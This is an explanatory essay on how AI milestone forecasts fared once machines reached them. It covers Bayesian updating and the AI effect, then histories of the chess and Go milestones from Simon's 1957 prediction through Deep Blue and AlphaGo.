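# What Happened to AI Forecasts Once Their Milestones Were Reached

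## What a milestone forecast claims, and what should follow when it is settled

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a task or test result that someone names before any machine has achieved it. Examples include beating the world chess champion, passing the American bar exam, winning a gold medal at the international mathematics olympiad for school students, and proving a famous open conjecture. Researchers, philosophers and journalists have named such milestones since the 1950s, sometimes to measure progress and sometimes to identify what they thought machines would not soon do. Machines have since achieved many of them, a few much later than enthusiasts promised and others years before most experts expected. We can therefore compare what people said beforehand with what the same people said afterward.

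A typical statement about a milestone makes two claims, a forecast and an inference. A milestone forecast is a public statement of when, or with what probability, a machine will reach the milestone. A milestone inference is the claim that reaching it would show something larger, such as general intelligence (roughly, the ability to handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle) or nearness to it. Suppose a critic writes that no computer will beat a grandmaster within twenty years, because chess takes real understanding. The twenty-year limit is the forecast and the remark about understanding is the inference, and the critic could be right about one and wrong about the other. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, reached the milestone but could do nothing except play chess. A forecast could also miss by a decade while the inference proves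 correct, because the machine that eventually does the task has the larger ability.

In arguments, people often confuse the forecast of whether a machine will do a task with the inference about what its success would show. Someone who gave long odds against a machine doing a task may respond, once a machine does it, that the task turned out to need only fast search. That may well be true, but it concerns the inference, and the long odds were still a mistake.

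Both sides also need a way to agree on what happened. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. An arbiter is a person or body the parties choose in advance to judge whether a result meets those rules. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can let the model meet the written criteria without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

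### A worked example

An update is a change in a stated probability in response to new evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its proper size. Suppose a person assigns a 20% probability to a larger hypothesis, H, that machines with general intelligence will exist within fifteen years. They think a certain milestone has a 60% chance of being reached in the next five years if H is true, and a 20% chance if H is false.

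These numbers contain both claims. The forecast is the overall chance of the milestone, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28, or 28%. The inference is the gap between the 60% chance if H is true and the 20% chance if it is false. Their ratio, 3, is the Bayes factor. It measures how many times likelier an event is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds of the hypothesis. The odds of H start at 1 to 4. If a machine reaches the milestone, they rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If the five years pass without success, the chances of that outcome are 40% under H and 80% otherwise, so the factor is one half and the odds fall to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%.

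Now suppose a machine succeeds and the person says, "It turns out the task never needed H." This amounts to raising the probability of success without H from 20% to 60%, the same as the probability with H. The Bayes factor is then 1, so the probability of H stays at 20%. The table compares this revision with the original numbers and a smaller revision.

| What the person holds | Milestone if H is true | Milestone if H is false | Implied forecast | H after success | H after a miss |
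|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original view | 60% | 20% | 28% | 43% | 11% |
| "It needed H less than I thought" | 60% | 40% | 44% | 27% | 14% |
| "It never needed H" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row has implications that people who retreat to it seldom accept. Somebody who believed those numbers all along should have forecast the milestone at 60%, but this person said 28%. They should also have seen five more years of failure as little or no reason to doubt H. The revision may still be right, because a look at how the machine did the task may show that the 20% was too low, and there are tests for telling a justified revision from a convenient one. A person who revises openly admits that the earlier view was mistaken in two places. Moving the goalposts means replacing the milestone with a harder one after a machine reaches it, without admitting that the earlier claim failed.

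An enthusiast can do the same if the five years pass without success, by saying that H never implied success at this particular task so soon. That lowers the 60% to 20%, so the factor is again 1 and the probability of H does not change.

### Why expected movement is zero

The chance of success in the example is 28%, and success would raise H by about 23 points. The chance of a miss is 72%, and a miss would lower H by about 9 points. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall are both 6.4 points, and they cancel. They always do. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the general rule and a short derivation. The probability of H splits into the part where the evidence E turns up and the part where it does not:

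P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two later beliefs, each weighted by how likely it is to come about, and it equals the present belief. So anyone who would become more confident after a success must become less confident after a failure, even if only slightly.

Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. The courts took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, since witches were thought to feign virtue, and they treated fear and calm in prison the same way. Someone who watched a single trial saw only one branch of this reasoning and could find it passable, but Spee had seen every branch. Commentary on AI milestones has the same weakness, because the public hears how a commentator interprets the outcome that occurred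 but not how they would have interpreted the other one. Commentators can avoid this by writing down both interpretations beforehand, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano did before machines won gold at olympiad mathematics. A pre-commitment is a statement, made before the outcome is known, of what will count as the milestone and how one's beliefs will change.

A person can follow the rule and still predict the direction of their next update, though people sometimes think otherwise. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives an example of a person who is 80% sure that a coming model will be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it is not. Their overall estimate today is 42%, and they should expect, with 80% confidence, to become more worried. The likely rise is only 8 points and the unlikely fall is 32, so the expected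 change is zero.

People should therefore think there is at most a 1 in x chance that their probability for something will later grow x-fold. If the chance were higher, the average of their later probabilities would exceed their present one. A person at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this limit both to people who doubt there will be a catastrophe and to people who expect one. Someone 99.99% certain of catastrophe should think there is less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

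If a person gave a milestone a 90% chance, reaching it can multiply their probability for H by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so reacting calmly is correct. The same reaction from someone who gave it a 5% chance needs explaining, because reaching it could multiply their probability for H by as much as 20. An observer should therefore check the forecast before judging whether a calm reaction is honest.

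A person's estimates can also conflict before any milestone is reached. Carlsmith had published a 5% estimate for catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% estimate that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then. Together these implied about 92% confidence that catastrophe would be avoided if the systems were built. Carlsmith realised that he expected to feel much less confident than that when facing such a system, and he decided that the 5% was too low. The essay stresses that the rule is no reason to keep an old estimate for consistency, and that someone who was at 0.1% last year and is at 10% now does better to say "oops".

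### The AI effect

The AI effect is a common pattern of revision in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, as something AI researchers had met repeatedly. The best-known formulation, "Artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", is attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* helped to spread it from 1979. In his *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and gives his original wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

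The popular version of Tesler's remark is a joke about what counts as AI research. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by an intelligence they suppose to be unique to humans. Whenever a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do something, these people must call that ability something other than intelligence. Anyone who reasons this way has chosen the bottom row of the table for every task in advance. That position is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with having named a task as a test.

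Pride is only one explanation for why people feel unmoved when AI reaches a milestone. *A very short history of some times we solved AI* (Togelius, 2020) suggests another. It is a mock chronicle that describes each breakthrough in the breathless tone of its day, beginning with the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. The entries for the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 are identical. Togelius suggests that people partly just got used to each ability as it moved from the headlines into phone apps and cars. Carlsmith describes a similar reaction firsthand. When a long-imagined ability arrives in an ordinary week, in the same old apartment, it is easy to feel that it can't be what one had in mind. This kind of habit explains why people feel unmoved, but it gives no reason to think they should be.

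The other explanation in Togelius justifies moving the goalpost. When a machine does a task that everyone thought required intelligence, but plainly lacks intelligence in other respects, people have learned something about the task. On this view the moving goalpost "is not really a problem", and AI research has slowly dismantled a confused concept of intelligence. Togelius doubts that general intelligence exists in people or machines.

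This is a good argument for revising the inference, but its supporters usually overlook some of its consequences. Someone who has picked several tests of intelligence and found that none of the tasks required it has learned that they are bad at picking tests. They should trust their next test less, including when machines fail it. If passing wouldn't show general intelligence, failing is weak evidence that a machine lacks it. Togelius also warns that researchers who announce the arrival of general intelligence at every breakthrough are crying wolf, and that people will stop listening.

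### How experts defend failed forecasts

The best evidence on what forecasters do after a miss comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in the question in the 1980s, when he watched American advisers explain away the rise of Gorbachev. Liberals had been sure that Reagan was a dangerous fool, conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent, and neither side seemed to learn much. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes his resulting study, which covered 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts. Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

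The experts typically rated how likely each of three possible outcomes was on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. They barely beat a rule that gives every outcome an equal chance. Tetlock said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events the experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

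Louis Menand's 2005 review in *The New Yorker*, reprinted in part in Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”*, lists several defences that experts gave when their forecasts turned out wrong: the forecast was off only on timing, an improbable event intervened, the expert was almost right, or the expert was wrong for the right reasons. Collins's book review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* reports that some experts objected to the question, complaining that the time horizons were too short to show the trends they had in mind. It also reports that forecasters who began the study confident in their skill sounded by the end like radical sceptics about forecasting itself.

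Tetlock tested some of these excuses and found little support for them. Experts who said their own prediction had been a near miss almost never accepted that excuse from rivals. Some said they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side, but adjusting the scores to credit this did not close the gap between the worse forecasters and the better ones. The experts who wanted their predictions judged over a longer period held such different ideologies that, as Collins notes, only a few of them could be right about the long run.

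The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called experts with one big theory hedgehogs, and those who drew on many small and conflicting ideas foxes. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs about 59% as much as Bayes' theorem prescribed and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs revised theirs in the wrong direction. In the worked example, success should raise the probability of H from 20% to 43%. At these rates, a fox would raise it to about 33% and a hedgehog to about 24%. This is only an illustration, because the study was about politics, not technology.

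Two other findings help explain the slow movement. Few experts, when making a forecast, asked unprompted how likely the event would be if their own view of the world were wrong. An expert who leaves out this probability, which is the third column of the table, can choose it after the event to be whatever number least weakens their view. Many experts also remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they actually had, so they saw no error to correct.

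Tetlock found that partisans across the political spectrum used these defences, and that optimists forecast no better or worse than pessimists. In AI, sceptics need a defence when a machine succeeds, and optimists need one when the predicted date passes and the milestone has not been reached. Optimists commonly say that the system nearly reached the target, that funding collapsed, that the benchmark was a poor one and the real progress was elsewhere, or, above all, that the date was a little early.

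That last defence is sometimes fair, because a period in which nothing happens can be weak evidence. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Alexander, 2024) gives an example from the war in Ukraine. One theory is that each new Western weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and the other is that it has no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a strike should lower the probability of the first only to 48.5%. The drop should be larger when a theory gives the event a higher chance. If an optimist thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and the rival theory is that it has none, the probability of the optimist's theory should fall from 50% to about 34% after three years without the milestone, and to about 10% after ten.

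## Chess: from the ten-year forecast of 1957 to Deep Blue in 1997

The first famous milestone forecast in AI was about chess, and it missed by thirty years. On 14 November 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk, joint work with Allen Newell and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

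Only the chess forecast had an obvious test. A word like "important" soon proved hard to apply. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which he believed the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a sceptical report for the RAND Corporation, traced the same proof to Pappus, around AD 300.

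Simon also told the banquet that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Chess mattered to this hope because the first AI researchers thought that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour, according to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the history in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and that plenty of brilliant people play mediocre chess, which anyone could have noticed in 1957.

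The programs of the time gave little reason to expect a champion by 1967. One at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a reduced six-by-six board. The program that Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a colleague who recalled reading about that program and laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

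Simon and his colleagues repeated the predictions about the theorem and the music in 1958, but the passage that Dreyfus quotes does not include the one about the chess championship. In 1966 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, defended the chess forecast as a reasonable statement of what researchers considered "a possible goal for the near future". This was a much weaker claim than Simon's, because a goal can be possible even if nobody reaches it. When the tenth anniversary came, none of the field's meetings compared the predictions with the results, as Dreyfus later complained.

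### What Dreyfus had predicted

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote in his 1965 report that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about 1965, not made a prediction. He repeats this defence in a note in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the last edition of his 1972 book, and quotes the sentence in context to support it.

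He was right about the sentence, which closes a paragraph on the programs of the day. But the report also contains a forecast. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them well. He put chess and Go in an area where exhaustive calculation is impossible in practice and people rely partly on a global intuition of the position. He expected little progress there and thought significant developments would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He added that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. At least one journalist took this as a prediction. A magazine piece of the time, which the blog Afflictor reposted as *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, summed up the report as showing that computers "can't, and won't" do what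 Simon had promised.

Dreyfus gave no date and no test of what would count as a significant development, and Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, used this against him by asking whether MacHack was one. If Dreyfus said no, because MacHack was merely a good tournament player, then his boundary lay beyond most human performance, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence weren't deluded. If he said yes, then his way of finding boundaries had failed in the one case anyone had checked, and nobody could tell where else to trust it. Papert's other objection, which turned out to be the important one in chess, was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

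In a footnote to the 1965 report, Dreyfus himself observed that wherever anyone had compared them, in chess among other fields, programs without human-like rules of thumb had done at least as well as programs with them. He correctly took this as a failure of the attempt to imitate thought, but he didn't consider that programs without such rules might keep improving. In the early 1970s he wrote that MacHack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", and that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers.

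Muehlhauser expected to side with the critics of Dreyfus's 1965 report, but after reading it he came to think that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. That reading is fair and makes much of the report defensible, but not the part about chess, because the machine that eventually beat the world champion was a digital computer that searched through moves and scored positions, as programs had done in the 1950s.

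### The Levy bet

John McCarthy, another founder of AI, lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a workshop in Edinburgh in 1968 and remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet that no program would beat him in a match within that time, and McCarthy accepted for £500. Levy recalls in *The History of Computer Chess Part 5* that he was earning £895 a year at the time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, the sum more than doubled when Papert, the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California joined McCarthy's side, although in other accounts Michie shared the stake from the start.

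In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, in Toronto. He won 3.5–1.5 (Chesspedia, *Levy David Neil Lawrence*), losing one game. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly. Kozdrowicki had still not paid the following February, when Levy named him in a computer-chess newsletter. Levy won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, 21 years after McCarthy bet that a machine would beat him within ten.

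Levy's bet was only on whether the forecast would come true. Nobody had staked anything on what a win would show about intelligence, so when it was over there was little to argue about except an unpaid debt. The even odds show only that each side thought its chance of winning was better than half, though Levy's willingness to risk more than six months' pay suggests he was surer than that.

Levy was less successful when he predicted that computers would never do something. At a tournament in 1974 he told the computer scientist Ken Thompson that no computer would ever play the ending of rook and pawn against rook correctly. Thompson calculated that night that a computer could work out the correct result for every possible position and store the results in a table. Levy dismissed the idea because the winning lines were too long, although looking up a result in a table doesn't require searching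 those lines. He won $100 from another team that failed to program the ending within a year. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov of the Soviet program Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, with the Soviet endgame expert Yuri Averbakh as arbiter. Levy lost about a year later. He had judged well how fast the programs he knew would improve, but Thompson was proposing a different method.

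### What a machine champion would mean

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but that "they will not be exclusively chess programs". He expected them to be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, so that one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

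Hofstadter labelled this a speculation. In terms of the previous section's worked example, he gave a machine without general intelligence almost no chance of becoming champion, so a machine champion would have been almost conclusive evidence of general intelligence.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, told a French interviewer in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him because no program could have human intuition and imagination. He asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview.

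Others doubted beforehand that the result would show much. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that a program could produce all the right answers in Chinese without understanding a word, because it would only be manipulating symbols by rule. By the same argument, no chess result could show understanding. By 1990 McCarthy was complaining that competition and commerce had taken over computer chess. He said it was as if geneticists after 1910 had "organized fruit fly races" and bred flies to win them, a remark quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991) described chess as a testbed and "not the end in itself", and asked whether search alone would be enough to win the title.

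Experts disagreed about the date as well. A panel at a computing conference in 1984 couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that one would do so by 1998. He extrapolated from the ratings of the best programs, which were rising by around 45 points a year while those of the best human players were nearly constant. He also forecast the AI effect, writing that people would then have to think better of computers, worse of themselves or worse of chess, and that he expected them to think worse of chess.

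### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue examined the moves it could make, the replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, then scored the resulting positions. The difficulty is the number of positions. Papert's memo gives 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves. If each side's turn counts as one step, looking six steps ahead means 30⁶ lines of play, or about 729 million, and looking twelve ahead means 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷. At 200 million positions a second, the speed IBM usually quoted, the twelve-step search would take more than eighty years.

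A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the answer. If the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move allows a reply that costs it a rook, it can reject the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies, because the first move is already better. If the program always examined the best moves first, the twelve-step search would shrink to roughly 2 × 30⁶ positions, or about 1.5 billion, which takes seven seconds. No program orders its moves that well, but a player in a championship game has about three minutes per move. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue, later reported that it searched about twelve steps deep on average in that time, and much deeper along lines with checks and captures.

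At the end of each line of play, special-purpose chips scored the position on some 8,000 features, such as king safety or a rook on an open file. The team weighted these features largely by hand, with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. For the opening, the machine had a book of about 4,000 positions prepared by grandmasters, backed up by a database of 700,000 master games. When only a few pieces were left, it could look up the result in tables of the kind Thompson had thought of after his argument with Levy.

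A 2013 profile of Hofstadter, excerpted that year in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I*, puts Deep Blue's top speed at 330 million positions a second and says that Kasparov could evaluate only a few dozen before he had to decide. Kasparov must therefore have been choosing his moves in a different way. Deep Blue's parts were useful only for chess. Its chips generated chess moves, its scores measured chess positions and its book contained chess openings, so making it faster would have brought it no closer to talking about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, points out that it could not even answer simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one.

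Early researchers had expected that a champion chess program would need principles that carried over to other kinds of thinking. Simon had argued in 1962 that expert players find combinations through selective rules of thumb, not by thinking faster than other people. That may be true of people, but Deep Blue won largely through speed, so its victory was little evidence that machines could do other kinds of thinking.

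### The two matches and what people said

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. An improved version beat him 3.5–2.5 in New York in May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Strictly, this did not fulfil Simon's forecast, because the match was an exhibition and Kasparov kept his title. Hardly anyone has insisted on the difference, and they were right not to, because Simon had allowed for the possibility that the rules would bar a machine.

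Before the second match, Hofstadter gave up his claim that only a general intelligence could beat the chess champion. A program that did nothing except play chess had just beaten Kasparov in a game, and Hofstadter saw that this was enough to refute the claim. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told *The New York Times* in February 1996. He compared the machine's success to flying without flapping one's wings, and said it didn't make Kasparov any less deep a thinker. He openly made the revision listed in the bottom row of the previous section's table.

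Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote his review after the 1996 match, judged Hofstadter's guess more favorably than Hofstadter did. He called it "thoroughly disproved by the event", but thought the match had proved it profoundly right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. He thought the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame this ability. But if Kasparov's victory was evidence for the value of abstraction, his defeat the following year had to be some evidence against it, at least within chess. Davis could still be right that a mind capable of abstraction can do far more than one without it, but then neither match was much evidence for or against that claim.

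By 2013 Hofstadter had become more dismissive. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in the profile, which is also excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He says we learned nothing from its success about how people play. He had disliked that style of AI since early in his career, but his 2013 remark gives no sign that he had once expected a machine champion to be a general intelligence.

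Kasparov took longer to give up the idea that chess moves of this quality required a human mind. After losing a game in 1996, he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. In 1997 some of the machine's moves seemed so human to him that he suspected IBM of secretly getting help from a strong player, and he demanded to see its records. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, one of the moves Kasparov took for a spark of intelligence was a glitch. The program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard made it play one at random. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov withdrew the suspicion of cheating and wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

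People who had voiced reservations beforehand had less to revise. Searle said in 1996 that a machine that beats us at chess is no more important than a pocket calculator that beats us at arithmetic, which was consistent with what he wrote in 1980. This position was easy to maintain because his argument had never ruled out any performance by a machine. McCarthy, who had conceded his own failed forecast in 1978 and paid his bet on it, kept repeating his fruit-fly complaint about computer chess. The chess programmer Anthony Cozzie replied that search is the most efficient way for ordinary computers to play chess, and that nothing had stopped McCarthy from writing another kind of program.

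In 1997 Dreyfus said on American television that brute force had won in a closed, formal game and that everyday life is different. He had already distinguished formal games from everyday understanding in 1965, so his reservation predated Deep Blue's win. But he had also placed chess beyond a limit that he then thought digital computers would soon reach, and he was wrong about chess.

Kurzweil's date was one year too late, which made his forecast by far the most accurate of these. He was also right that people would think less of chess. That reaction was mostly correct in this case, although his prediction can make it sound like a mere excuse. The builders had described Deep Blue's method, so anyone could see how little of it applied outside chess.

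### Hofstadter's later change of mind

In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, Hofstadter said he preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid". In 2023 he said in Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast episode on his reflections about AI, that he had always thought machines could rival human intelligence in principle, but that the goal had seemed too distant to worry about. Then, he said, computers began doing things they weren't supposed to be able to do, at a faster and faster pace. He said it was traumatic to have "some of your most core beliefs about the world" collapse, and that he now expected machines to eclipse people soon.

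Hofstadter's examples began with Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, followed by Go, translation and answers to hard questions in ordinary language. In 2013 he had responded to Deep Blue's victory with "so what?", but he later treated it as the first sign of a trend. These views are compatible. Deep Blue's method gave almost no evidence that machines were becoming generally intelligent, but the match did show that Hofstadter had misjudged what a difficult task required. Each later surprise of the same kind gave him more reason to distrust his sense of what was far away. He could have begun to distrust it in 1996.

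Hofstadter did not come to admire the new systems. In an essay for *The Atlantic* that same summer, he examined a passage that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, had written in his voice about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found it glib and nothing like him, and said he was baffled that thoughtful people wanted to hand their intellectual work to such systems.

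## Go: a milestone that arrived earlier than most players and programmers expected

After Deep Blue's win, people who thought chess had been too easy a test often named Go as a better one. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. In a July 1997 *New York Times* article by George Johnson, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut said that it might be a hundred years, "maybe even longer", before a computer beat humans at the game. His reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. Johnson added that a program beating a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

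Hut was right about the programs of 1997, but their weakness was poor evidence of how fast they would improve. Another forecast from that year was a bet. Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale of 1 to 9 dan. The programmer Darren Cook asked people when a 1-dan program would appear, and John Tromp, a Dutch 1-kyu player, found the answers too optimistic. According to computer-go.info, a site that records games between programs and people, Tromp offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted. The American Go E-Journal reported that Tromp won the bet in late 2010, but the program Zen beat him 3–1 in a rematch in January 2012. In *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*, a forum thread about the rematch, one player still felt sure that no computer would beat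 him for twenty years, because he thought each further step was getting harder.

By 2014 several well-informed people thought the milestone might be about a decade away. Rémi Coulom, the author of the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that it would take "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that rate continued. A new method had persuaded Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, that a machine could plausibly beat the grandmasters soon. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he says in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, which he wrote with two colleagues.

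David Levy, who won the chess bet against John McCarthy, had been telling people that Go would take until about 2035.

### Why the chess method failed at Go

A Go player has about 250 legal moves, compared with 30 or 40 in chess. With perfect move ordering, a computer as fast as Deep Blue could search twelve steps ahead in seven seconds in chess, but would need about 28 days in Go.

Scoring positions was the harder problem. A chess program can start by adding up the values of the pieces, since a queen is worth more than a pawn. A single Go stone is worth very little, and its value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not be clear for a hundred moves. Levy explained in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that strong players talk of one side having "better shape" but can't define this well enough for a programmer to use. He had reasoned that programs would improve slowly if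 experts could not state what they knew.

Around 2005, programmers found a way to do without the scoring. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays random moves from a position to the end of the game, many thousands of times, and counts how often each side wins. If it wins 73% of the random games that start with move A and 54% of those that start with move B, A is probably better. The program then runs more of its simulations on the promising moves. This method brought programs to the level of strong amateurs, but IEEE Spectrum reported in 2014 that progress had slowed again.

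### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. It kept the tree search but guided it with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training gradually adjusts.

The policy network took a board position and gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, adjusting it each time to make the human's move more probable, until its first choice matched the human's 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from games it won more likely. DeepMind used these self-play games to train the value network, which estimated who would win from a given position, a scoring function that nobody had managed to write by hand. Each of its 30 million training positions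 came from a different game so that it could not memorise results.

During a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each step a simulation followed the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all the moves, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1, the search has run 100 simulations, and Q runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. A natural-looking move with P = 0.40, tried 80 times with an average result of 0.50, scores 0.55. An odd-looking move with P = 0.05, tried three times with an average result of 0.56, scores 0.69, so the search tries the odd move next. The policy network's probabilities guide the search at first, but good simulation results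 can outweigh them.

When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout and passed the average back up the search tree. Once the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, five games to nil. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and Silver and Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo* that the program had also won all but one of 500 games against other programs. Conn (2016) collected AI researchers' reactions in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that the field had been waiting for this but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook,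 pointed out that the best players were considerably stronger than Fan, but he would not predict that human supremacy would last much longer.

Levy conceded at once, writing "Well, I was wrong" and adding that at least he had not bet on it this time. As with the rook endings in 1974, he had not allowed for a new method, in this case a program that learned shape from examples without anyone having to describe it in words.

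DeepMind had arranged a match for March with Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his era. In a statement quoted in the AFP report *Game over?* (2016), Lee said he had heard AlphaGo was surprisingly strong and getting stronger, but he was confident of winning "at least this time". He told reporters the question was whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. On the eve of the match, after hearing how the program worked, he thought 5–0 less likely. He lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth.

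Lee had studied the Fan Hui games, and most professionals agreed with him that the October version of AlphaGo would have lost to him. But it had five more months of training before they met. After the first game he said he had not expected to lose, and after the third he said that Lee Sedol had been defeated, not humanity. Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player, wrote during the match that AlphaGo could not beat him, but it beat him 3–0 in May 2017.

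### Was it a decade early?

DeepMind wrote in its *Nature* paper that people had thought a program was at least a decade away from defeating a professional. Demis Hassabis, the head of the company, said at the news conference that many researchers had expected it to take another five or ten years, according to Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*. Both statements describe what people expected, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI risk, cited the paper that same day for a different claim, that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go.

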